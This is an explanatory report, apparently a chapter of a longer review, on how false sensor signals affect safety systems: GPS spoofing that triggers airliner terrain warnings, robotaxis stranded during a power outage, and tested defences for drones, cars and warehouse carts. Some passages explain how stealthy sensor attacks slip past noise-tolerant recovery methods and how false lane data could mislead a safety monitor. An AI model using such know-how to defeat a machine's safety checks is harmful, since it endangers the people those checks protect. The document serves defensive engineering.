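In 2016, an official at the railroad association argued that the industry had never had "a cyber-driven derailment" outside test environments, and questioned the need to act. A record without incidents is some evidence that attacks are rare, but it doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If attacks occur at random at a steady rate and the industry notices every one, then after 20 years without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 7 years, at the 95 percent confidence level.

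The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because attackers respond to new tools, political conflicts and published research. Before 2017, operators of safety controllers could have cited a record without known attacks too, but Triton then showed that someone was willing to put considerable effort into attacking these controllers. One well-investigated case establishes that an attack path exists, and a designer can reasonably act on it without knowing how often attackers will use that path.

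The public cases are also not a representative sample. Investigators found Triton because its programmers had made mistakes, and a better version might have stayed hidden. Passengers saw the Polish trains stop, and some of the people sending the stop signals also played an anthem. Less noticeable attacks, especially those that disable a safety system without triggering it, are much less likely to appear in any record. But journalists and security companies pay more attention to a possible attack than to an ordinary fault, so reports of false alarms may make attacks seem more common than they are.

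Poland's computer emergency team recorded 28 successful intrusions and 72 attempts in the country's transport sector between January 1 and August 24, 2023, according to Industrial Cyber. These figures cover information systems, not safety systems, and like the counts in the robot-flaw database, they do not give a rate of attack.

Better records could at least help investigators find the source of a false alarm. Longo and colleagues developed a method that estimates a transmitter's location from the messages aircraft already broadcast during an alert. In simulations of the attack type they considered most plausible, its median error was 855 meters. They calculate that it could have narrowed the source of the alerts near Washington to 4.3 square kilometers within about 40 minutes, after two aircraft had reported alerts. However, this was a 33 percent confidence region, so the method estimated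 that the transmitter was more likely to be outside it.

The method also assumes a single, stationary transmitter and needs data that aircraft do not always send. For some kinds of phantom aircraft, the messages include no position, and aircraft do not broadcast traffic advisories. Longo and colleagues propose adding both the position and the advisories to the standard. Investigators would then know sooner where to look, but to establish intent they would still have to find out who was operating the transmitter and why.

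## Observation of working fleets: false alarms and stopped vehicles

Unlike single incidents, records from many machines can show how often a safety system receives false inputs and how people react to the system afterwards. Airliners, whose terrain warnings rely on satellite positioning, provide the largest such record. They are not physical AI systems, but their warning system is a safety monitor, and it receives false signals on hundreds of flights a day. Robotaxis provide a smaller record of a different problem, in which cars stop as designed and then block the road.

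### How a false position causes a terrain warning

An airliner's ground proximity warning system tells the pilots to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its basic functions use a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground below. False satellite signals do not affect these functions, but the altimeter cannot detect a mountain ahead. An enhanced version of the system can warn of one because it compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored terrain map.

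This look-ahead function takes its position directly from the satellite receiver, according to *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a briefing from the international pilots' federation IFALPA. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) adds that the function can use the aircraft's motion sensors as a backup for horizontal position but still relies on GPS for altitude. If a spoofed receiver reports 1,000 feet while the aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet, the system may find high ground ahead on its map and order the pilots to climb. A false position can also prevent the system from warning about a real mountain.

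Receivers check satellites against one another, but engineers designed this check to find a single faulty satellite. If all the signals are false, they can agree perfectly and pass the check. Pilots can also tell the navigation computer to ignore GPS, but the workgroup's *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* explains that this does not protect the terrain warning system, which has its own connection to the receiver. Many pilots believe that it protects both systems.

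### Why the warnings continue

A receiver uses the satellites' positions to calculate its own. It downloads the satellites' orbits and stores them with an expiry time. Spoofing can leave false orbits in its memory, and if the false signals also carried a wrong date, the receiver may keep those orbits long after it should have replaced them.

The receiver can appear normal at first, because the satellites overhead may be ones whose orbits it has stored correctly. Over the next few hours, some of these satellites set and others rise, including some whose stored orbits are false, and the calculated position gets worse. OPSGROUP cites a flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024 whose reported track was erratic for the whole journey after spoofing near the start. The group considers false stored orbits a plausible explanation for such cases, but not a result of every spoofing encounter.

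Many receivers keep the stored orbits when they restart themselves, so only a full reset clears them. IFALPA advises pilots to record any suspected interference in the aircraft's technical log so that engineers can reset the receiver on the ground, and warns that the effects may otherwise appear on a later flight. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

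### Why crews switch the warnings off

Pilots cannot mute or turn down a repeating terrain warning. This leaves them to either ignore it or follow the checklist and fly the mandatory evasive maneuver, according to *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (Clausnitzer, 2024), a presentation from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Stopping for an unlikely hazard made sense for the warehouse cart because a needless stop has minor consequences. A needless pull-up can be much more serious. At cruising altitude, a steep climb can slow an airliner towards a stall, injure passengers not wearing seat belts, or take the aircraft into the path of another. Some crews told the workgroup that their speed had fallen rapidly into the danger range. False warnings during an approach have also led pilots to break off landings at around 4,000 feet, a maneuver they rarely practise at that height.

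At 35,000 feet there is no terrain to hit, so ignoring the warning is reasonable. The crew guidance recommends inhibiting the look-ahead function at cruising altitude if the airline's procedures allow it. This removes the distraction with little loss of safety, provided that the crew switches the function back on before descending and the receiver has recovered by then. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows*, published earlier in 2024, had already reported that false warnings were routine, sometimes hours after the spoofing, and that many crews were inhibiting the system. Those crews still had the basic warnings, which give less time to react.

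Crews who leave the system on may stop trusting its warnings. The workgroup reported that pilots had begun to doubt terrain warnings and respond late, although it relied on their accounts and did not measure reaction times. It suggested that, instead of responding immediately as trained, pilots take a short time, perhaps five seconds, to consider their altitude and look outside. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 350 metres in that time. Pilots may be able to see on a clear day whether the warning is real, but in cloud near a mountain they would lose part of their safety margin and might learn nothing.

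### The 2024 workgroup

About 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials took part in the workgroup, which OPSGROUP organized over six weeks in the summer of 2024. The workgroup reported that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August, up from about 300 a day early that year.

Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services produced these estimates by looking for false positions in the signals that aircraft broadcast. They could not detect every case, so the true numbers may be higher. All the figures show a steep rise, but its exact size is uncertain. The workgroup counted 41,000 spoofed flights between July 15 and August 15, or about 1,300 a day, and OPSGROUP's earlier article gave 200 a day for the first quarter and 900 for the second.

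The workgroup also surveyed flight crews and received 1,997 replies. About 70 percent rated their concern about the effect on flight safety as very high or extreme, and 91 percent as at least moderate. Nearly all the respondents were pilots, 56 percent of them from airlines and 26 percent from business aviation. The survey appendix does not include the number of people OPSGROUP invited or the way it invited them.

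Respondents were therefore volunteers rather than a known sample of the profession, and pilots who had experienced spoofing had more reason to reply. Of the respondents, 74 percent said they had experienced it, but OPSGROUP warns against applying that figure to pilots in general, and the same caution applies to the 70 percent. The survey is better evidence of how spoofing affects the crews who encounter it, 77 percent of whom reported at least a moderate effect on their workload.

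### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent figures measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN report by Hunt from April 2026, quotes an estimate from Benoit Figuet, the founder of SkAI Data Services, that "GPS interference" affects about 900 flights a day. That term can include both spoofing and jamming, which drowns out the satellites' signals with noise. IATA's figures count losses of GPS signal in flight data that airlines share.

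| What someone counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with signs of spoofing | Summer 2024 | About 1,500 a day |
| Flights affected by GPS interference | April 2026 | About 900 a day |
| Losses of GPS signal recorded by aircraft | 2025, provisional | 57.1 per 1,000 flights |
| Reports of GPS interference received by Finland's transport agency | 2025 | 1,704 in the year |

The first two rows do not show that spoofing has fallen by 40 percent. One flight can lose the GPS signal several times, so the third row does not mean that 5.7 percent of flights lost GPS.

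IATA's own series is more useful for judging the trend because it uses the same measure each year. Signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, then barely changed in 2025. The series may miss some spoofing, since a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position without losing the signal. IATA was still developing a separate measure for spoofing in February 2026.

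A different IATA database, which collects incident reports, recorded 67 percent more jamming and 193 percent more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. The current wave of spoofing began in September 2023, so the 2023 count includes only about four months of it. Pilots may also have become better at recognizing and reporting spoofing. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, mixed up these counts, presenting the 67 percent as a rise in all incidents and the 193 percent as an "overall increase".

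Official guidance now treats the loss of trust as a hazard in its own right. The FAA first published a guide to satellite interference in December 2025 and updated it in the spring of 2026. According to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), the guide covers effects on pilots, including mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts. Hunt quotes the guide: "Once trust in these systems is lost, it can be difficult to regain."

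Some people in aviation are less worried than the survey's respondents. Figuet called the risk manageable, and Ron Hay, the president of IFALPA, told CNN that passengers did not need to worry about safety. But Hay also thought it was dangerous that pilots were coming to see the false warnings as normal.

### Military protection and civilian risk

The workgroup found no example of a direct, targeted attack on a civilian aircraft. It attributed nearly all the spoofing to military units near conflict zones. These units use false signals to divert drones and missiles, and sometimes to disrupt shipping, and airliners pick up the same signals. In 2026, IATA also identified military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation.

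An event in August 2024 supports this explanation. Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea from which Russian forces had been spoofing GPS, and spoofing in the area then fell significantly. OPSGROUP believed ships had been the target, and Ukraine's navy said Russia had used the rig to endanger civilian navigation. The fall in spoofing is good evidence that the signals came from the rig, but not of their intended target.

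A military unit that spoofs GPS to stop a drone gains security, while the crew of a passing airliner loses part of its protection against hitting a mountain. The locked door example shows the same kind of antagonism, but the door's owner could weigh burglary against fire and choose a design. The military unit and the airline are separate organizations, often in different countries. The airline can change its route or procedures, but it cannot switch off the transmitter. The official account of the phantom aircraft near Washington describes a similar conflict within one government.

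Military jamming can also affect aircraft far from any war. On May 14, 2026, an air ambulance crashed near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing four people, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the investigators' preliminary report does not establish how much it contributed, if at all.

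Interference had a clearer role in an earlier disaster, although it did not bring the aircraft down. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, in Russia, and its pilots reported "pull up" warnings. They failed twice to land in fog and turned back. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president has since said that Russian air-defence missiles, fired at a Ukrainian drone, exploded near the aircraft. Figuet and Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told CNN that the aircraft would probably have landed at Grozny if its satellite navigation had worked.

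A European action plan published in March 2026 proposes, among other things, that the military give aviation authorities timely information about sources of interference. That would help crews prepare without requiring armed forces to stop using interference as a defence. Advance notice is easier to give for a planned test than for a drone attack, and a public warning could reveal to an enemy where the defences are.

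### Robotaxis that stop and block the road

Robotaxis have a simpler safe state than aircraft because they can usually stop. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco exploited this by placing traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, which stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. As in the experiments with harmless objects beside a road, the sensors were working and the cars were designed to be this cautious. Protesters had to walk up to each car, which limited how many they could immobilize at once.

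On December 20, 2025, a large power outage in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars, which nobody had attacked, froze in the middle of rides and disrupted traffic, as Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm its choice first. The outage caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

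Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as trouble started. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

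### How remote assistance becomes a bottleneck

Remote assistance is economical because few cars need it at the same time, so a small team can serve a large fleet. Suppose 20 people answer requests from 800 robotaxis, each request takes one minute, and each car drives for an hour between requests. The fleet makes about 13 requests a minute and the team can answer 20, so only about 13 cars are stopped for assistance at any moment.

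Now suppose a power cut makes each car request help after every 20 minutes of driving instead. If no car had to wait, the fleet would make about 38 requests a minute, but the team can still answer only 20. Cars therefore start moving again at 20 a minute and drive for 20 minutes each, so only 400 are moving at any time. The other 400 are stationary, and each waits about 19 minutes before anyone attends to it. Tripling how often each car needs help has increased the number of cars blocking the road about 30 times.

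Congestion can make this worse because each request takes longer. If answers took two minutes instead of one, 600 of the 800 cars would be stationary. Stanford CIS, the university's technology-law center, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so someone might have to free particular cars before others could move. A system that treats each car as a separate case may handle this poorly.

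The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A larger team would not help a car that cannot reach it. Hundreds of cars that depend on the same people and network can fail together. Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

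Three days after the outage, Waymo said it was updating its fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Cars that can attribute dark traffic lights to a power cut should need less human confirmation, which would relieve the bottleneck. The change would also remove a human check at some junctions and make the cars rely on the outage information. Anyone who could falsify that information might influence many cars at once, so it would need the same protection as any other safety input.

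### Telling an attack from a side effect or a fault

Operators can often use fleet data to distinguish spoofing from a broken receiver. If dozens of aircraft over the eastern Mediterranean all report that they are at Beirut airport, a false signal is a far better explanation than dozens of simultaneous faults. When a single aircraft loses GPS, the cause is harder to identify. Its equipment may have failed, and IATA also lists solar storms, reflections and malfunctioning television transmitters as possible causes.

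In July 2025, for example, a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv lost both GPS receivers, gave a false "pull up" warning, and then spent a week on the ground. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* (2025) said GPS interference was undoubtedly the cause. The location makes that likely, but the incident's headline mentioned only a double GPS failure. Crews in flight may also not know at first whether they have a technical malfunction or a problem affecting the wider airspace, according to Franklin (2026) in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for the European Union's aviation safety agency.

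*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes Boeing software that can reduce this uncertainty after a flight. The software records an aircraft's symptoms of interference and its location at the time, then sends the data to Boeing. If other aircraft had the same symptoms in the same place, an airline has less reason to suspect its own equipment.

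Telling an attack from a side effect is harder because it depends on what the sender intended. A signal meant for a drone and one meant for an airliner could leave identical records. The workgroup found no targeted attack, which is reassuring, but one would be difficult to pick out in a region where hundreds of flights are spoofed every day. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all threats of this kind in real time.

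Data on workload have gaps too. One air traffic control center gave the workgroup 2,021 reports of jamming and spoofing from the first seven months of 2024, and classified 595 of them as spoofing. In 382 cases, controllers had to direct an aircraft that could no longer navigate by itself. There were also 36 terrain warnings and 8 climbs not coordinated with controllers. Interference thus shifted work from pilots to controllers, but the rate per flight is unknown because the center did not give its total traffic. An oceanic control sector did compare GPS failures with its total traffic, and they rose from 1 percent in January to 3 percent in June.

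Waymo's count of 7,000 junctions has a similar limitation. It shows that the cars could often cope without traffic lights, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times they stopped and could not continue. To learn whether lost connections or an overworked team caused most of the delays, an investigator would need to know when the car sent each request, when a person received it and when the car moved again. Waymo presumably has those records, and a regulator could ask for them.

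## Tests of defences and the standards that require them

A machine that receives a false signal usually has to respond before anyone knows who sent it or why. Engineers can prepare it for this in several ways, but each has drawbacks and makes the machine depend on something new.

| Defence | What it protects against | What it costs | What the machine then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | A fault or false signal that affects one sensor | Parts, power and a way to settle disagreements | Sensors with no weakness in common |
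| Authenticated safety commands | Forged commands | A short delay, and keys to manage | Keys that are valid when someone needs them |
| One-way monitoring links | Commands from an intruder at the remote end | Remote repairs and updates | People who can go to the machine |
| Signed updates | Changes to the code after the developer signed it | Slower repairs | The developer's computers, signing key and survival |
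| Graded safe states | Harm from an unsuitable stop | Tests of every state and every change between states | Sensors good enough to choose the right state |
| Recovery that continues the task | Crashes and abandoned tasks | Computing power and training | A correct diagnosis of which sensor is false |

### Sensors, links and updates

Al-Eryani's condition on 2q channels sets how many false channels a monitor can tolerate, but engineers still have to work out which channels a single attacker could reach.

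Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, gave an automated car two ways to detect objects. Normally, several different learned models run at once, and a voting program leaves out any model whose output differs too much from the others. If a separate monitor detects an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to simpler software without machine learning. This software groups lidar points into shapes and classifies rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians.

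The team tested both monitors on a real vehicle, but designed them to handle faults and unfamiliar scenes, not attacks. The simpler software relies on lidar, and the learned models may use it too, so a false lidar signal could mislead both. An attacker might also make the car switch to the simpler software by placing an unfamiliar object in view.

The design also helps investigators. The car starts recording whenever a monitor raises an alarm, so it can keep the raw sensor data from suspicious moments without storing every trip. In one project that Aslam and colleagues cite, a vehicle produced about 33 gigabytes of data per kilometre. However, the car would not record a deception that neither monitor noticed.

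A one-way link, like the gateway the FBI recommends for plants, would let an intruder at the far end watch the warehouse cart but not control it. However, the cart could not receive replies, so it could not check that its warnings arrived, and the monitoring room would need its own alarm for when the readings stop.

European law will make a one-way link hard to use on some carts. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, provides for a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machines where relevant. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the supervisor may only order the machine to stop, start or move to a safe position, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive. This short list limits what an intruder could do, but anyone who blocked the link could stop every cart that depends on it. One compromise would be a one-way link for cameras and logs, with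 a separate authenticated channel for the three permitted orders.

Signed updates make a machine's owner dependent on its developer. Machines often last 20 years or more, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. If the developer goes out of business or loses its signing key, nobody can issue a fix that the machine will accept. A machine that accepts software from others avoids this problem, but it may also accept an intruder's software.

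Graded safe states let a machine slow down, retreat or put down its load instead of always stopping, but they give engineers more to test. A machine with two states, running and stopped, has two possible transitions, while one with five states has up to 20. Each state can also create its own danger. Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework* describes a widely shared video of a robot that became highly unstable because its programmers had told it to keep its balance no matter what. The article does not identify the robot, so this is only an anecdote, but it shows how a sensible safe state can become dangerous when a machine is programmed to maintain it without limits.

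### Recovery that continues the task

A drone that lands when its sensors become unreliable may come down somewhere dangerous or be captured by an attacker, as Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*. Recovery methods try to keep the drone flying instead. They use its recent motion to estimate what the compromised sensor should be reading, and steer by that estimate.

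Estimates get worse the longer they go without real measurements, so a defence that ignores every sensor can cause navigation errors. In one experiment, researchers attacked two of a drone's five sensors while it used an earlier method that ignores all five. The drone climbed to 18 metres during takeoff instead of 10, and later landed 15 metres from its destination. The team's method, DeLorean, identifies the sensors under attack and keeps using the rest. It recovered the vehicle in 93 percent of tests in which several sensors were attacked.

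A defence that prevents a crash may still let a vehicle break its operating rules. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) describe a drone that flew at 15 metres after an earlier method saved it from crashing, although its instructions set a minimum of 25. Their system, SpecGuard, is a neural network that learns in simulation to follow 12 such rules, including distances from obstacles and limits on where the vehicle may go. It takes over from the normal controller when a separate detector reports an attack, and later hands control back.

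The researchers compared SpecGuard with five earlier methods on a simulated drone and a simulated ground rover. Each attack targeted one of six types of sensor. Overt attacks introduced a large error at once, while stealthy attacks introduced small errors whose effect built up. The researchers tested each method on 1,200 missions under each kind of attack. They counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle got within 5 metres of its final destination.

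| Method | Recovered, overt attack | Recovered, stealthy attack | Rule violations, stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 92.1% | 90.4% | 14.8% |
| DeLorean | About 46% | 43% | 69.5% |
| PID-Piper | 37.5–46% | 39.8% | 70% |
| SSR | 37.5–46% | 35% | 81% |
| UnRocker | About 46% | 17% | 86% |
| FTC | 37.5–46% | 17% | 90% |

UnRocker and FTC did much worse under stealthy attacks because they were built to ignore small fluctuations, which are usually accidental noise. A stealthy attack stays small enough to look like this noise, so these methods ignore it and let the error accumulate.

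None of SpecGuard's failed recoveries ended in a collision, compared with at least 81 percent of the other methods' failures. False alarms also did little harm in simulation. When the researchers activated SpecGuard without an attack, it broke none of the 12 rules in 500 missions.

DeLorean's two results suggest that none of these percentages should be taken as a general success rate. It recovered 93 percent of the time in its own tests but about 46 percent in SpecGuard's, although two researchers worked on both. The earlier tests assumed that nothing stood in the vehicle's path, while the later ones included city streets, parks and attacks meant to cause rule violations. SpecGuard's rate might also fall in tests designed by other researchers.

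Each attack on SpecGuard affected only one type of sensor, and the researchers created the attacks in software instead of sending real signals. Attacks on the barometer, which measures height, had no effect because the vehicle could also get its height from satellite positioning and a motion-tracking camera. An attacker who could deceive all three would remove that protection.

On real vehicles, SpecGuard recovered a drone in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20. It used about 15 percent more processor time on the drone and about 14 percent more on the rover. With so few missions, the drone's result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 68 percent.

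### A monitor that uses machine learning

SpecGuard uses a learned controller as its fallback, whereas runtime assurance normally requires a verified one. Verified monitors are more predictable, but they can be so cautious that a machine gets little done. Bansal and colleagues designed Synergistic Simplex to reduce this caution by letting a verified monitor use some machine-learning output, which safety certification standards normally prohibit.

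The monitor finds obstacles by analyzing the geometry of lidar points. The height an obstacle must have for the monitor to be certain of detecting it at a given distance can be calculated, and so can the speed at which the car can safely travel as a result. But the monitor does not recognize lanes on its own, so it may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex gives it the lane boundaries from the learned driving model. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

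The monitor may use a learned function only if that function neither feeds into nor relies on the one the monitor checks. Lane detection qualifies because the driving model does not use lanes to find obstacles, or obstacles to find lanes. A program that prepares data for the obstacle detector would not qualify, because a fault in it could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

Bansal and colleagues made the learned model miss a stationary obstacle in a simulator, with 10 runs for each design:

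| Result | Learned model alone | Earlier verified monitor | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both monitors prevented a collision by stopping the car, so neither car finished its route. In a different simulator, the monitor also sent the obstacle's location to the car's planner, which found a way around it in 29 of 39 runs. The team has not yet tested both kinds of communication in one system.

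The guarantee covers faults in the learned obstacle detector, not deliberate attacks on the car. It assumes that every sensor works correctly, that obstacles are stationary or moving away, and that the lane boundaries are correct. It would still hold if an attacker only made the detector miss an obstacle, because the cause of the miss does not matter. But an attacker who also made the car misjudge where its lanes are could make the monitor release the throttle when it should brake.

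Bansal and colleagues argue that using lane data adds no new kind of failure, because the earlier monitor did not guarantee safety when lane data was wrong either. Their equations show that using this data can still add risk. Suppose wrong lane data causes an unsafe plan 10 percent of the time, a missed obstacle does so 50 percent of the time, and wrong lane data misleads the monitor 40 percent of the time. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the chance of an unsafe plan is 10 percent with the earlier monitor, 28 percent with Synergistic Simplex and 55 percent with no monitor.

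The definition of independence allows lane detection and obstacle detection to use the same camera, so one false image could cause both to fail, even if two unrelated faults rarely occur together.

### Should a cart obey a stop message that fails authentication?

Suppose warehouse staff can stop the cart by radio, and each message carries a code proving which transmitter sent it. A message that fails the check may be a forgery, or it may come from someone in danger whose transmitter has an expired key. The cart could ignore the message, slow down and alert staff, or stop. The following rates are invented for illustration:

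- Staff send 10 genuine emergency stops a year, and 1 in 500 fails authentication.
- Someone sends 50 forged stops a year, all of which fail authentication.
- Missing a real emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop.
- Slowing down prevents 90 percent of the harm in a real emergency, and a needless slowdown is a tenth as bad as a needless stop.

A cart that ignores these messages misses one real emergency every 50 years on average, which is as bad as 20 needless stops a year. A cart that obeys them misses none of these emergencies but makes 50 needless stops a year. Slowing down is the best choice, with harm equal to 7 needless stops a year.

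The cart could also have a stop button wired directly to its brakes. The button needs no authentication because nobody can press it from a distance. If someone reaches it in time in 95 percent of the cases where a genuine radio message fails, the cart that ignores such messages misses only one emergency every 1,000 years.

| Response to a message that fails authentication | Yearly harm without the button | Yearly harm with the button |
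|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 20 | 1 |
| Slow down and alert staff | 7 | 5.1 |
| Stop | 50 | 50 |

The harm is measured in needless stops. With the button, the cart should ignore the message, because a person in danger nearly always has another way to stop the cart. But if people send fewer than nine forged messages a year, slowing down would be better even with the button.

Authentication failures may come in clusters, which an average rate of 1 in 500 doesn't show. If a transmitter's key expires, for example, all its messages fail until someone replaces the key. If the cart is designed to stop whenever a regular authenticated signal fails to arrive, an expired key causes a needless stop right away instead of a missed stop during an emergency.

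The Machinery Regulation requires a similar combination for remote-controlled machines. They must respond only to signals from the intended control units, and must stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. Authentication prevents an outsider from forging a stop command, but the outsider can still cause a false trip by blocking the validation signal.

Restart commands are easier to handle, because ignoring a genuine one only causes a delay. The cart should therefore always reject a restart command that fails authentication. The figures would be different for a drone, because a sudden stop in the air can do as much harm as a missed stop command, and nobody can reach a button on it in flight.

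### What the standards and laws require

Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They differ in whether they require engineers to consider safety and security together.

| Document | How it treats the overlap | Joint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition), for safety-related electronic systems | Recommends a security threat analysis if deliberate misuse is reasonably foreseeable | Advised |
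| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on AI and functional safety | Discusses malicious inputs as a risk, but sets no requirements | Absent as a requirement |
| ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots | Includes cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety | Required within that limit |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), for road vehicles | Requires engineers to rate how attacks could affect safety, and to communicate with other disciplines | Safety must be considered, but a single joint analysis is not required |
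| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 20, 2027 | Requires that connections to other devices do not create hazards | Required in effect |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties from December 11, 2027 | Requires a security risk assessment that considers users' health and safety | Required for security's effect on safety |

IEC 61508 is the most general of these standards, and Control Engineering recommends it as a starting point for physical AI.

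The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 made cybersecurity part of robot safety, and WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025*, a training session on the changes, lists threat assessments among the main points. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), however, the part of the standard on robots themselves does not apply to household, medical, military or police robots, or to service robots that the public can access. That part therefore does not cover many of the machines in which researchers have found serious flaws, such as window-cleaning robots.

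The Machinery Regulation covers more kinds of machines. Its section on "protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device "does not lead to a hazardous situation", as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The regulation does not prescribe a method for analysing safety and security together, but a manufacturer could hardly show that it meets this requirement without considering both what an intruder could change and what the machine would then do.

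A planned European standard, EN 50742, sets out how to do that. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives its scope, which includes both accidental and malicious corruption. Manufacturers would first identify the software, data and connections that safety depends on. They would then estimate how easily someone could corrupt each one, weigh this against the possible harm, and assign each safety function one of four security levels.

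If the safety control system detects corrupted data, the machine must go into a safe state. This rule is sensible for most factory machines, but it also lets anyone who can corrupt the data stop the machine. Manufacturers would need to allow for that in the same analysis.

EN 50742 was still in its final vote in October 2026, about three months before the regulation's start date. Five industry associations had already asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until December 11, 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. In CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), they argued that manufacturers would otherwise have to do two rounds of compliance work. European trade unions opposed an earlier version of the request. According to IBF Solutions, the unions argued that companies that had not prepared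 since the rules were announced would not do so with more time.

The January 20, 2027 date appears to stand. In November 2026, Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* still said that machines sold from that date must list the software they need to operate safely and record every intervention in it, including authorized ones. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that manufacturers have no transition period in which they can choose between the old and new rules.

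According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moves the rules for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2, 2028 to write the detailed requirements, more than 18 months after the cybersecurity requirements begin. In the meantime, the regulation's general safety requirements apply to machines with AI.

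The Cyber Resilience Act is partly in force; its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Act covers most connected products but, according to Springlex's *CRA regulation* (2024), excludes motor vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own EU rules. A warehouse cart will therefore generally have to meet both the Act and the Machinery Regulation, while a robotaxi will be exempt from the Act.

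The Act's risk assessment refers to the health and safety of users. ISO/SAE 21434 uses the broader term "road users", which includes pedestrians. A robot maker that considered only its customers could overlook people who work near the robot but never operate it.

### Joint or separate assessment

Joint teams are useful because some dangers appear only when someone considers an accident and an attack together. Two examples are the fire alarm that releases a door lock and the recovery methods that ignored small errors. An engineer concerned only with noise would have called that tolerance a strength. IBF Solutions advises machine builders to have safety designers and IT specialists work closely together from the early design phase.

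A joint assessment may also avoid duplicated work. The industry associations estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million for each basic machine design, and that duplication could cost some manufacturers an additional €5 million. The estimates come from companies that want the rules postponed, so they may be high. About 90 percent of the first estimate is for six full-time employees over two years, so a company that already has such staff might spend less.

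The case for separation is that safety functions are easiest to verify when they are small and rarely change, whereas security software must change whenever someone finds a new flaw. Suppose a machine receives four security updates a year for 20 years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an unnoticed safety fault. If the safety function is part of the updated software, the chance of at least one such fault is about 8 percent. If the function runs separately and changes only twice in that time, the chance is about 0.2 percent.

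The Machinery Regulation supports some separation of safety functions from other systems. It requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives it orders. A small safety controller with few connections also gives an intruder fewer ways to reach it.

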